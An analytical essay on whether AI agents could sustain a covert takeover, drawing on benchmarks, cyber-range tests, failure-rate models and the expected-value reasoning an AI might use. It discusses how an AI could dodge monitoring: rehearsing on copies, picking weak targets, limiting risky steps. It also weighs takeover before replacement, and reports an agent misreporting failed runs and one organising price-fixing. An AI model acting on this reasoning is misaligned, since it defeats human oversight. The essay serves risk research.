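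Agents also do worse when people judge the whole piece of work. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real jobs from two open-source software projects, which took people 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, roughly as expected from its one-hour time horizon. METR then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand and found none was ready to use. Most lacked adequate tests or documentation. Even the four that had passed the developers' tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of human repairs each, about a third of the time a person took to do a whole job.

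In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes from five models without telling them which changes came from an AI. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. That figure is adjusted for their inconsistency, because they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already adopted. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old, and the agents couldn't revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of passing review.

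Missing documentation would not make a takeover attempt fail, but secrecy also has unwritten standards. A covert action has to work and look normal to anyone who reads the logs, and the agent has no test for whether it looks normal. An agent that passes explicit tests but neglects what a human reviewer would notice is poorly suited to covert action.

These losses can eliminate a time horizon as well as shorten it. If half of an agent's passing solutions were unusable at every task length, its success rate could never exceed 50%, even on tasks that took a person one minute, so it would have no 80% horizon.

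### Work inside the AI companies

The best evidence about tasks that people want done comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which estimates how often agents completed tasks for its researchers without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
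|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents may have improved less than the table suggests, because the mix of tasks changed and researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a trained model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

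Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers OpenAI's data from January to July, reports that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An AI working against its developers could hardly ask them for such help.

Researchers still find the agents very useful. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents, though interviewees also complained about the agents' research judgment and "AI slop". An agent that fails more than half the time can still be useful if a competent person discards its failures.

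Fitting METR's curve to the October figures allows a rough comparison with METR's benchmark. If the two groups of tasks typically took people about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon inside OpenAI was around 2.25 hours and the 80% horizon was around 16 minutes. METR's figure of 27 hours is about twelve times that 50% horizon.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds an even larger gap. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR time horizons. At 80% success, these benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as the horizons inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google, for matching models. The original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 110 times too long by the same standard. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, and argues that benchmark builders tend to pick clear-cut tasks because a program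 can score them.

In his most dramatic comparison, Naam puts the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of only about 12 and 9 minutes. But the 26.7 hours is an estimate from the index, and it is very high compared with METR's direct measurement in November, which was up to 27 hours at *50%* success. If the 50% and 80% horizons differ by the same ratio as they did for GPT-5, METR's measurement implies an 80% horizon of about five hours, which is 25 times OpenAI's internal figure rather than 133.

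Naam considers three objections. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index might not be the ideal measure. This affects Naam's exact ratios more than the conclusion, since a twelvefold gap remains at 50% success without the index. A second is that Anthropic might be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best models can do. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so this has to be checked with other tests.

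The third objection is that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible. Researchers often don't know in advance whether an idea can work, whereas METR can check that its tasks have solutions. Suppose 15% of the delegated tasks were impossible. An agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, but at only 59% of them to reach 50%. If 20% were impossible, a perfect agent would just reach 80%. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap at 80% but less of the gap at 50%, which makes the twelvefold figure a better summary than Naam's ratios.

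An AI attempting takeover would also run into tasks that turn out to be impossible, and would have to recognise them before it wasted months on them or exposed itself. METR's benchmark doesn't test whether an AI can do this.

### Professional work from start to finish

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Human graders score the results against the standard Epoch expects of an employee, and 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

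One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes would matter a lot in a long project. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the other models' abilities. A benchmark's scoring program would have marked this wrong with no further consequences, but in a longer project the agent would have based its next decisions on a false result.

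Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The models tended to stick with their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with that preference would struggle to notice a bad plan when nobody else was assessing it.

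The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, according to Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2.

Fable's lead in both tests partly supports the objection that Anthropic is ahead, at least on messy work. But Opus 5.5 did no better than GPT-6 Astra on the freelance projects, so the lead is more Fable's than Anthropic's. The increase from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months suggests that messiness is not a permanent barrier. Agents do much worse on messy work than on tidy work, but they are catching up with people on both.

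Everyone involved in these tests wanted the agent to succeed. A freelancer's clients may be vague about what they want, but they don't sabotage the work.

### When somebody might fight back

Cybersecurity tests have come closest to simulating an attack on a defended target. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the UK AI Security Institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for the model to find, and it followed many practices security experts recommend.

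*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives more detail.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
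| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier tests. Henry de Zoete, its chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The newer models succeeded even without a planted solution. This is evidence against one version of the argument that benchmarks overstate ability, which holds that models succeed only because somebody has planted a solution for them to find. That was a reasonable view in the spring. The newer models' record is also much better than one might expect from the 46% success rate inside OpenAI, although GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted nearly two days.

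The test still left out most of what makes an opponent dangerous. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it acknowledges that its simulated networks generally lack active defenders, defensive software and penalties for setting off alarms. A model could therefore act without trying to avoid detection and try again after every failure. The result shows that the model could get through strong technical protections, but not that it could do so against active defenders.

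The institute also measures time horizons for cybersecurity. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Models then beat the new projection too. The trend is therefore not limited to METR's tasks, but the institute's tasks have the same main weakness, because no one is trying to stop the agent.

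Simulated businesses and games do include opponents. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, then move at the same time, so a player has to win allies who may be lying. In 2022, Meta's Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. AI systems have been able to outnegotiate ordinary players for years, at least in a game with fixed rules and short conversations.

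Simulated businesses last longer and have looser rules. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine company for a simulated year while some suppliers try to cheat it. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,000 in February 2026, while Andon Labs estimated that good play could earn about $63,000. In a version where models competed, Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing agreement. It could carry out a strategy against opponents over hundreds of decisions, but not nearly as well as a good player could.

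Human opponents have been harder to handle. In late 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* let a version of Claude run a real vending machine in its newsroom. Reporters talked it into giving away stock, partly by showing it forged board documents, and the business lost hundreds of dollars. Newer models are probably harder to fool, but this failure differs from being unable to complete a long task. The agent could order goods and set prices well enough, but it lost money because people looked for its weaknesses.

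Even an AI that is far better than people can have such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat it. It exploited a type of position that KataGo misjudged. Human players then learned the trick and used it successfully.

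KataGo would have seemed nearly unbeatable in tests against ordinary opponents. Wang and colleagues could find its flaw because they could play against it as often as they liked. AI companies have the same advantage over their own models, since they can run copies in thousands of invented situations and study how the copies behave. This helps only if the company suspects a problem and tests the right situations, and it works less well if the model can recognise that it is being tested.

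### Do the figures overstate or understate the danger?

On one reading, benchmark time horizons greatly overstate what an AI could do in a takeover attempt. The best agents already do about twelve times worse inside OpenAI than METR's figure suggests, even though the researchers there want them to succeed. An opponent would reduce performance further by changing the situation whenever the agent had worked it out. Secrecy would also rule out many of the experiments and second attempts that agents rely on.

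OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results on 6 October, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reports. The errors did little harm because OpenAI could correct them. An AI that made a comparable error while deceiving its developers might not be able to undo it.

On the opposite reading, an average over many tasks underestimates an attacker, because an attacker can choose what to attempt. An employee also has to do the parts of the job they are bad at. An AI seeking power could avoid anything that required research judgment and choose steps it could check, such as gaining access to computers. It could also try in many places at once and would need only one success. On this reading, Zero Energy is more informative than Epoch's tests, because it shows how well a model can do on work that suits it.

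How much the extra attempts help depends on what happens when one fails. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If failures have no consequences and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. But if each attempt also has a 5% chance of exposing the AI and ending all further attempts, exposure is five times as likely as success on each attempt. The overall chance of success is then at most about one in six, however many attempts the AI is prepared to make.

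Choosing better targets would still help, because it could raise the 1% or lower the 5%, but having more copies to make attempts would not. Defenders can lower the AI's chances by sharing warnings, so that an alarm in one place stops attempts everywhere else.

It also matters whether an AI could take over using only checkable steps. In the published scenarios, the AI always depends for a while on people who could stop it, and it can't run a program to check whether they are suspicious. That may be why METR's *Frontier Risk Report* found agents more able to start a rogue deployment than to sustain it. Starting one is mostly a technical problem with quick feedback, while sustaining it depends on how people react.

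There is little reason to think that measured task lengths greatly overstate what the best agents can do in technical steps against defences that don't respond, such as breaking into an unwatched network. They probably do overstate what agents can do in a whole takeover attempt, because agents do so much worse on messy work even when nobody opposes them. However, a twelvefold gap is only about three and a half doublings, so agents would close it in about thirteen months if horizons for messy work doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's measured horizons do. Naam's finding that the gap is widening suggests that it would take longer.

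### A test that would separate the two readings

Nobody has published a test that varies only the opposition. Researchers could run one on simulated networks like Zero Energy. They would build networks that take skilled people anywhere from a few hours to a few weeks to break into, then measure each model's time horizon under three conditions.

1. Nobody defends the network, and the model can retry freely.
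2. A skilled security team with its own AI tools watches the network, and the run ends if the team identifies the intruder.
3. The same kind of team watches each of twenty different networks, and the model can choose which to attack and when to give up. An alarm in one network warns the others.

If benchmarks overstate ability against opponents, the model's time horizon should fall sharply from the first condition to the second and stay low in the third. If they understate it, the model should regain most of the lost horizon in the third condition by finding the weakest network and avoiding the rest. Repeating the third condition without shared warnings would show how much the model's success depended on defenders not communicating.

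Dependence on people would need a separate test. For example, a model could spend several weeks working for a simulated company whose staff knew that some of their AI assistants had a secret assignment, but not which ones. Researchers could compare how often the model completed its assignment with how often it completed the same work openly. If the gap grew with the length of the assignment, long covert projects would be much harder than METR's figures imply. If the gap stayed the same, an AI that could hide its aims for a day could probably hide them for a month.

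## Does a long undertaking need a long plan, or can an agent replan as it goes?

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will probably fail at a hundred-step job if a single mistake is enough to ruin it. When each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ, and 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. By this reasoning, a takeover attempt would almost certainly fail. If the race ending of *AI 2027* takes 5,000 dependent actions, the same agent would complete them all less than once in a billion trillion attempts.

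The calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. People make mistakes every day but still finish projects with thousands of steps, because they notice and fix most of their mistakes. If the agent fixes nine in ten of its errors, the share of steps that do lasting damage falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its chance of completing a hundred steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Its chance of completing a thousand steps would then be about 37%. The feasibility of a long undertaking therefore depends at least as much on how well an agent corrects its errors as on how rarely it makes them.

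### A half-life for AI agents

METR's tasks don't come divided into steps, but one can apply the same reasoning to minutes of human work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying isotope, with the 50% time horizon *h* as the half-life:

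chance of success on a task of length *t* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

In this model, each additional horizon length halves the chance of success, so doubling the length of a task squares that chance. An agent that completes Monday's work half the time will complete both Monday's and Tuesday's work a quarter of the time. Splitting a task into smaller steps doesn't change the total risk of failure, so six ten-minute subtasks are together as risky as one hour-long task.

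The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third as long as its 50% horizon. METR measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is closer to a quarter but within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

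People succeeded at long tasks more often than the constant-failure-rate model predicts. About half of METR's human attempts succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% succeeded at twelve hours. Ord gives the model's prediction for twelve hours as 6.25%, but the squaring rule gives about 0.4%, so the gap is larger than his essay suggests. This may be because people are better at fixing their mistakes. Ord also points out that the human figures combine people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern even if each person failed at a constant rate.

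A 200-hour task is 7.4 half-lives long for an agent with the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported. Under the constant-rate model, the agent has a 0.6% chance of success.

### Does the model still fit?

Ord no longer thinks the failure rate is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that added one parameter, *k*, to the formula, making it 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*). The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. The reanalysis estimated *k* to be below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

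The table compares the two formulas with METR's curve for an agent with a 27-hour horizon. METR's curve depends on a slope as well as a horizon, so the last column uses GPT-5's slope.

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 81% | 72% | 73% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 54 hours | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| 200 hours | 0.6% | 10% | 17% |
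| 2,000 hours | Practically zero | 0.01% | 3% |

The last two columns hardly differ up to 54 hours, but for a work year the odds in one are 300 times better than in the other. Ord reports that the two curves fit the data about equally well. The 0.6% figure is therefore probably much too pessimistic for a 200-hour task, but nobody knows what should replace it. Ord's revision also came before any agent had reached 27 hours.

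An agent's average failure rate can fall during long tasks even if the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on half of its tasks and 10 hours on the other half, and its failure rate is constant within each task. Its average chance of failing in the first hour is 3.7%. After 100 hours, the average falls to 0.7% per hour, because the agent has already failed nearly all the tasks with the shorter half-life. METR found that GPT-5 always solved some tasks near its horizon and always failed others, which suggests that real tasks differ in this way.

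Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve like those of most agents in METR's current dataset is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay level or rise within each task. Repeated runs of the same task give more information. Zhao found no sign in them that failure rates fall, and for some of the strongest models the rates appear to rise. But this conclusion holds only if the opening of a long task is as easy as a short task, and Zhao's experiments suggest that it may not be.

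In one of them, an open model called Qwen3-8B started from a given number and repeatedly multiplied and added numbers from two lists. When Zhao asked for 24 steps, 697 of 800 runs got all of them right, but when Zhao asked for 48, 573 of 800 got the same first 24 right. Accuracy on those steps fell mostly because the lists were longer. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, lost even more accuracy when the number of steps went from 48 to 96. Both models are small and the task is artificial, but the result undermines the idea that an agent has a fixed *p* that can be measured on short jobs and raised to a power.

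### Planning a few steps at a time

*Receding-horizon control*, also called model predictive control, is a standard way for engineers to run a long process without a long plan. Oil refineries have used it since the 1970s. The controller works out the best actions for the next few steps, carries out only the first, measures the result and plans again. It always looks the same distance ahead, so the end of its plan recedes with each step. The builder who decides every Monday what to do until Friday works in much the same way.

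AI agents already work in a loop of this kind. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) points out that failures can begin at any stage of the loop and compound over later cycles. The loop lets an agent replan, but the agent still has to interpret its observations correctly and be willing to abandon a plan.

Replanning stops errors from adding up. Suppose a current pushes a ship one kilometre off course each day, so that it would be 100 kilometres off after 100 days on a fixed heading. A captain who checks the ship's position and corrects course every morning will never be much more than one kilometre off, even without knowing that the current exists.

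Replanning along the way also makes planning much easier. Pilditch (2024) argues in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* that the number of possibilities grows explosively in large real-world problems, and that neither machines nor people can remove all of the uncertainty by thinking harder. If each step could turn out in three ways, a plan that covered every possible course of 20 steps would have to deal with about 3.5 billion cases. An agent that planned only two steps at a time would consider nine cases in each of ten rounds, or 90 in total.

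An agent that plans only a short way ahead can misjudge moves whose early results differ from their later ones. A builder who plans only to the end of the week, for example, might pour the foundations without leaving room for the drains. Engineers address this by scoring the position at the end of each short plan, so that the controller prefers positions from which it can do well later. The score supplies the long-range knowledge that the plan lacks. For an AI seeking power, a crude score might usually be enough, such as one that favors ending each week with more computing power and no more suspicion than before.

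A crude score works less well for choices that can't be undone. A builder has to plan the drains before pouring the concrete, even if the plumber won't arrive for months. An agent needs to look ahead from each irreversible choice to its consequences, which can be a much shorter span than the whole project. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's design of Agent-5 is such a choice, because if Agent-4 gave its successor the wrong goals, it might have no chance to correct them later.

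### Experiments with long runs

The simplest way to study endurance is to give a model a plan and see how long the model can follow it. Akshit Sinha and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then told them at every turn which words' numbers to add to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Small models that were perfect on the first turn still lost accuracy much sooner than large ones.

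Accuracy at each step also fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of a model's earlier answers and found that the model then made more errors of its own. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. GPT-5 completed more than a thousand steps in a single answer, while the next best model managed 432. Mistakes can make further mistakes more likely, which makes long runs harder than *p*ⁿ implies, but small gains in reliability also let a model complete much longer runs. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693.

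One remedy is to stop old errors from reaching the next step. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th number and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to about its level on a short task. In practice, this remedy requires somebody to know that the 24th number is correct.

Elliot Meyerson and colleagues took this remedy to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Their system solved the 20-disc version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. It gave each move to fresh copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which saw only the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one. The copies voted until one answer was three votes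 ahead, and the system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted.

Voting worked because a wrong answer rarely gets three votes ahead of the right one. If a copy gets one move in 500 wrong, it would make about 2,100 mistakes over the whole puzzle without voting. If the copies err independently, voting cuts the chance of a wrong move to about 1 in 124 million, which gives a 99% chance of a perfect run.

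In Meyerson and colleagues' experiment, no copy of the model looked more than one move ahead, so a very long undertaking doesn't require any single agent to plan far ahead. But the researchers supplied the strategy, which is the hard part of most projects, and every position had one correct move. If copies of a model share a mistaken belief about what an official wants, a vote among them will confirm the mistake.

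Agents do much worse on realistic tasks. Wang, Bai and colleagues built a benchmark called HORIZON, which makes tasks longer by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs from versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success rates held up fairly well at first, then dropped sharply once tasks passed a certain length. The drop came very early for web tasks and later for operating-system and database tasks.

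*p*ⁿ predicts that each extra step removes the same share of the remaining successes, so it does not predict a sharp drop. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did find the predicted pattern across 10,664 runs of nine models. Its result may be compatible with HORIZON's, because HORIZON plots success against the number of subtasks, and one more subtask can add several steps. Either way, good results on short tasks can be misleading. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* warns that passing a test at a benchmark's usual length is almost no evidence of performance twenty steps later.

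The agents in HORIZON could observe and replan throughout, so the opportunity to correct errors wasn't enough. Wang and colleagues looked for the reason by tracing where errors began in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The typical error began 18% of the way through the run and became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the agents had received evidence against the mistaken belief before they failed, and in 88% of those cases none of them acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

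Returning the agent to a saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These figures don't measure the share of errors agents normally catch, because the study left out successful runs, where agents may have repaired many. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, though its results mostly matched human labels of the decisive mistake. The systems were also older than the best agents of late 2026.

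Noticing an error seems to be hardest when an agent can rely only on its own judgment. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by rereading it without outside evidence. A program provides such evidence when it crashes, but an official who has become suspicious may deliberately hide it. An AI attempting takeover might therefore correct, for example, nine in ten of its technical errors but far fewer of its errors about people.

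### Mistakes that can't be repaired

Replanning helps only if the agent can still act on the new plan. In one of HORIZON's examples, an agent deleted a database backup before it had finished moving the data. When the move failed, there was no backup to restore, so replanning could not have recovered the data.

Suppose an agent errs on 1% of its steps and a tenth of those errors are irreparable. Even if it repairs all the others, which is the best recovery can do, it has a 90% chance of completing 100 steps without an irreparable error and a 37% chance of completing 1,000. The *p*ⁿ argument therefore still applies in a weaker form, with *p* as the chance that a step does no irreparable damage.

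In a covert takeover, getting caught may be the most important error the AI can't repair. If the AI has a 2% chance of discovery each week and discovery ends the attempt, it has about a 35% chance of remaining undiscovered for a year. The table shows how quickly this chance changes with the weekly risk, for one year and for the two durations from *AI 2027*.

| Weekly chance of discovery | Undiscovered after 4 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
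|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% | 77% | 46% |
| 2% | 71% | 35% | 4% |
| 5% | 42% | 7% | 0.03% |

These invented rates treat every week alike, but the real risk would depend on what the AI did. Waiting while behaving well might carry almost no risk, whereas copying itself to another company's servers might carry a lot. An AI could therefore survive a long wait if it took few risky steps, and it could check those steps more carefully. Voting among copies would help here because it catches a mistake before the AI acts. It would not help against a monitoring system that none of the copies knew about.

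Uncertainty about the weekly risk of detection also makes the AI more likely to stay undiscovered than the average risk implies. Suppose there is an even chance that monitoring doesn't work at all and an even chance that it has a 4% chance of catching the AI each week. The average weekly risk is still 2%, but the chance of lasting a year undiscovered is 56%, not 35%. The average failure rate fell across easy and hard tasks for the same reason.

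A plotter can sometimes recover after being discovered. In the scenario *AI 2027*, researchers catch Agent-4 behaving suspiciously, and the committee votes to keep using it. Hitler's coup attempt in Munich failed within a day, but he was out of prison by the end of 1924 and became chancellor about eight years later. Cortés lost the Aztec capital and later retook it. However, an AI company can retrain or delete a suspect model, whereas a government can't rewrite a failed plotter's aims. Whether an AI can recover from an error therefore depends partly on how people respond when they discover it, and shutting the system down quickly takes away its chance to replan.

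Replanning can increase an AI's risk of detection, because it requires gathering information. To learn what a monitoring system detects, for example, the AI might have to do something detectable. A ship's captain, by contrast, can check the ship's position every morning without that risk.

### Does dangerous planning exclude trial and error?

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, lists nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for, including long-horizon planning. A model has this capability if it can make plans with many interdependent steps, across many domains, and adapt them to unexpected obstacles or adversaries. Its planning abilities must also carry over to new settings and "not rely heavily on trial and error".

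The last condition rules out trial and error but not replanning, since the definition explicitly requires a model to adapt. An agent that changes course because a guard has moved is replanning, while one that finds the guard by walking into him is using trial and error. The distinction matters for steps that can't be retried after a failure, which is probably why the condition is there. A model that needs twenty failed attempts before it can succeed would not be much of a threat if people stopped it after the first.

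The definition therefore seems about right as a description of what the hardest steps of a takeover require, but it is too strict as a threshold for concern, because an AI could learn from its mistakes before the real attempt. It could practise on a copy of a computer system, or try out arguments in thousands of ordinary conversations before using one on a committee. The program that beat KataGo found a weakness by playing against it repeatedly and then won nearly every game, so someone who saw only the later games would have seen no trial and error.

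Practice works best when the AI can accurately copy what it will face, which is easier for software than for a government that has just become alarmed. Shevlane and colleagues' definition also requires a model to plan well across many domains. Some routes to takeover would need less than that, particularly if people had already handed over much of the power. A model that fails the definition could still be dangerous if it can safely rehearse the steps where a mistake would be irreparable and replan as it carries out the rest.

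## How much must an AI care about the distant future to attempt takeover?

An AI that could carry out a takeover would still need a reason to attempt one. Because the reward would come late, that reason depends on the AI's goal horizon, which is how far ahead it cares about results. In 2024, Carlsmith listed an adequate goal horizon as a condition for an AI to seek takeover rationally. The horizon has to be long enough for the AI to gain power and then use it. An AI that cares only about serving coffee within the next five minutes has nothing to gain from a takeover that takes three months.

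Carlsmith's framework still requires agentic planning and strategic awareness. The AI must also care about outcomes in the world, and its incentives must favour takeover. Those incentives depend on how much it would gain from power, how well it could do without that power, how likely an attempt is to succeed, how bad failure would be for it, and how strongly it objects to the necessary means, such as lying to people.

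Carlsmith considers the argument for a long goal horizon a weak point in the classic case for worry. Companies want AI systems that can, for example, make money over the next year, which requires a system to care about results up to a year away. It doesn't follow that the system cares about the whole future of the universe, as the classic case often assumes. But an AI may not need such a long horizon to attempt takeover. The AI in *AI 2027* gains control in about four months, so an AI that cared only about the coming year would have about eight months left to use its power.

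A sharp cut-off after a year would also be inconvenient for the AI's users. Someone who asks for the highest profit within a year would probably want to know about an investment that pays three times as much after 13 months. Developers therefore have commercial reasons to want AI systems whose concern for the future fades gradually.

### Weighing up a 90-day plan

An AI that chose by expected value would attempt a takeover if

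chance of success × value of power × discount for delay > value of not trying + chance of failure × cost of failure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that continuing its ordinary work is worth 1 to the AI, a failed attempt is worth −1, and an attempt has a 10% chance of success. The right-hand side is then 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so power must be worth more than 1.9 / 0.1 = 19 after discounting. The table shows this threshold applied to a plan that would take 90 days to gain power.

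| The AI's concern halves every | Weight of a payoff in 90 days | What power must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Day | About 10⁻²⁷ | About 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Week | 0.00013 | About 140,000 |
| 30 days | 0.125 | 152 |
| Year | 0.84 | 23 |
| Ten years | 0.98 | 19 |

If the weight an AI gives to future outcomes halves with each day of delay, its daily discount factor is 0.5, compared with 0.998 if the weight halves with each year. Developers of game-playing agents choose this factor directly, but how steeply a language model discounts over calendar time mostly emerges from training without anyone choosing it.

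If an AI's concern for the future takes about a year or more to halve, additional patience hardly affects its decision about a 90-day plan. Patience matters more if the payoff comes after three years, which is roughly when the AI in *AI 2027* no longer has anything to fear from humans. To justify an attempt, power would then have to be worth 152 to an AI whose concern halves every year, but only 23 to one whose concern halves every ten years.

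The AI also needs time to use its power. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines a model that wants as many paperclips as possible. It expects to make 10⁷⁰ of them if it takes over, but a dozen at most if it starts making them during training, so even a tiny chance of success seems to justify the attempt. If the model cared half as much about a paperclip for each day it had to wait, 10⁷⁰ paperclips on day 90 would still be worth about 10⁴³ immediately. But making anywhere near that many would take far more material than Earth contains, and reaching distant galaxies to get more could take millions of years. Only the paperclips the model could make in the first few days after the takeover would count for much.

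A model with modest aims has less reason to attempt takeover, however patient it is. If it wanted just one paperclip, takeover would do little more than let it make spares and check its work, so it would do better to make the paperclip now.

An impatient AI can still be dangerous. If it valued an outcome half as much for each day of delay, it would not plan a 90-day takeover, but the prospect of being retrained next month would not stop it from taking something valuable today.

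### Expected replacement works like impatience

Even a perfectly patient AI has to consider whether it will still be running when the payoff comes. Suppose the risk that its developer retires it is constant over time, and that it runs for six months on average. Its chance of lasting *t* months is then e^(−*t*/6), which is 61% for three months, 14% for a year and 0.25% for three years.

These chances reduce the value of a late payoff as a discount does. If the AI's concern also halves every year, a payoff in 90 days has a weight of 0.84 × 0.61, or about 0.5, and power has to be worth about 37 instead of 23. By contrast, an AI that expected to be retired after exactly six months could ignore that date when considering a 90-day plan, but would have no reason to start a one-year plan.

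Retirement matters only if the AI's goal disappears with the AI. An AI that wants paperclips doesn't have to make them itself, as long as some later system does. If each replacement had a 90% chance of sharing its predecessor's goal, the goal's chance of lasting a year would rise from 14% to 82%.

Carlsmith describes a company that trains a new model every year and will have no model able to escape for another two years. Today's model might deceive its trainers and keep its goal, yet gain nothing, because the model that eventually escapes may have a different goal. To benefit, today's model would have to shape next year's model, which would have to shape the one after it, while people monitored them. The problem disappears if the company's training methods happen to give all its models similar goals.

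### Can the AI afford to wait?

Some writers on AI risk argue that the threat of replacement would push AI systems to attempt takeover earlier, while they are weaker. In the usual story, an AI hides its aims until it is almost sure to win. But while it waits, further training may change its goal, or its developer may replace it with a better model. The AI would then lose everything it wanted, even if people would hardly care which useless goal an AI had. The first AI to attempt takeover might therefore be much less capable than the usual story assumes, perhaps worse than people at many tasks and far better at others.

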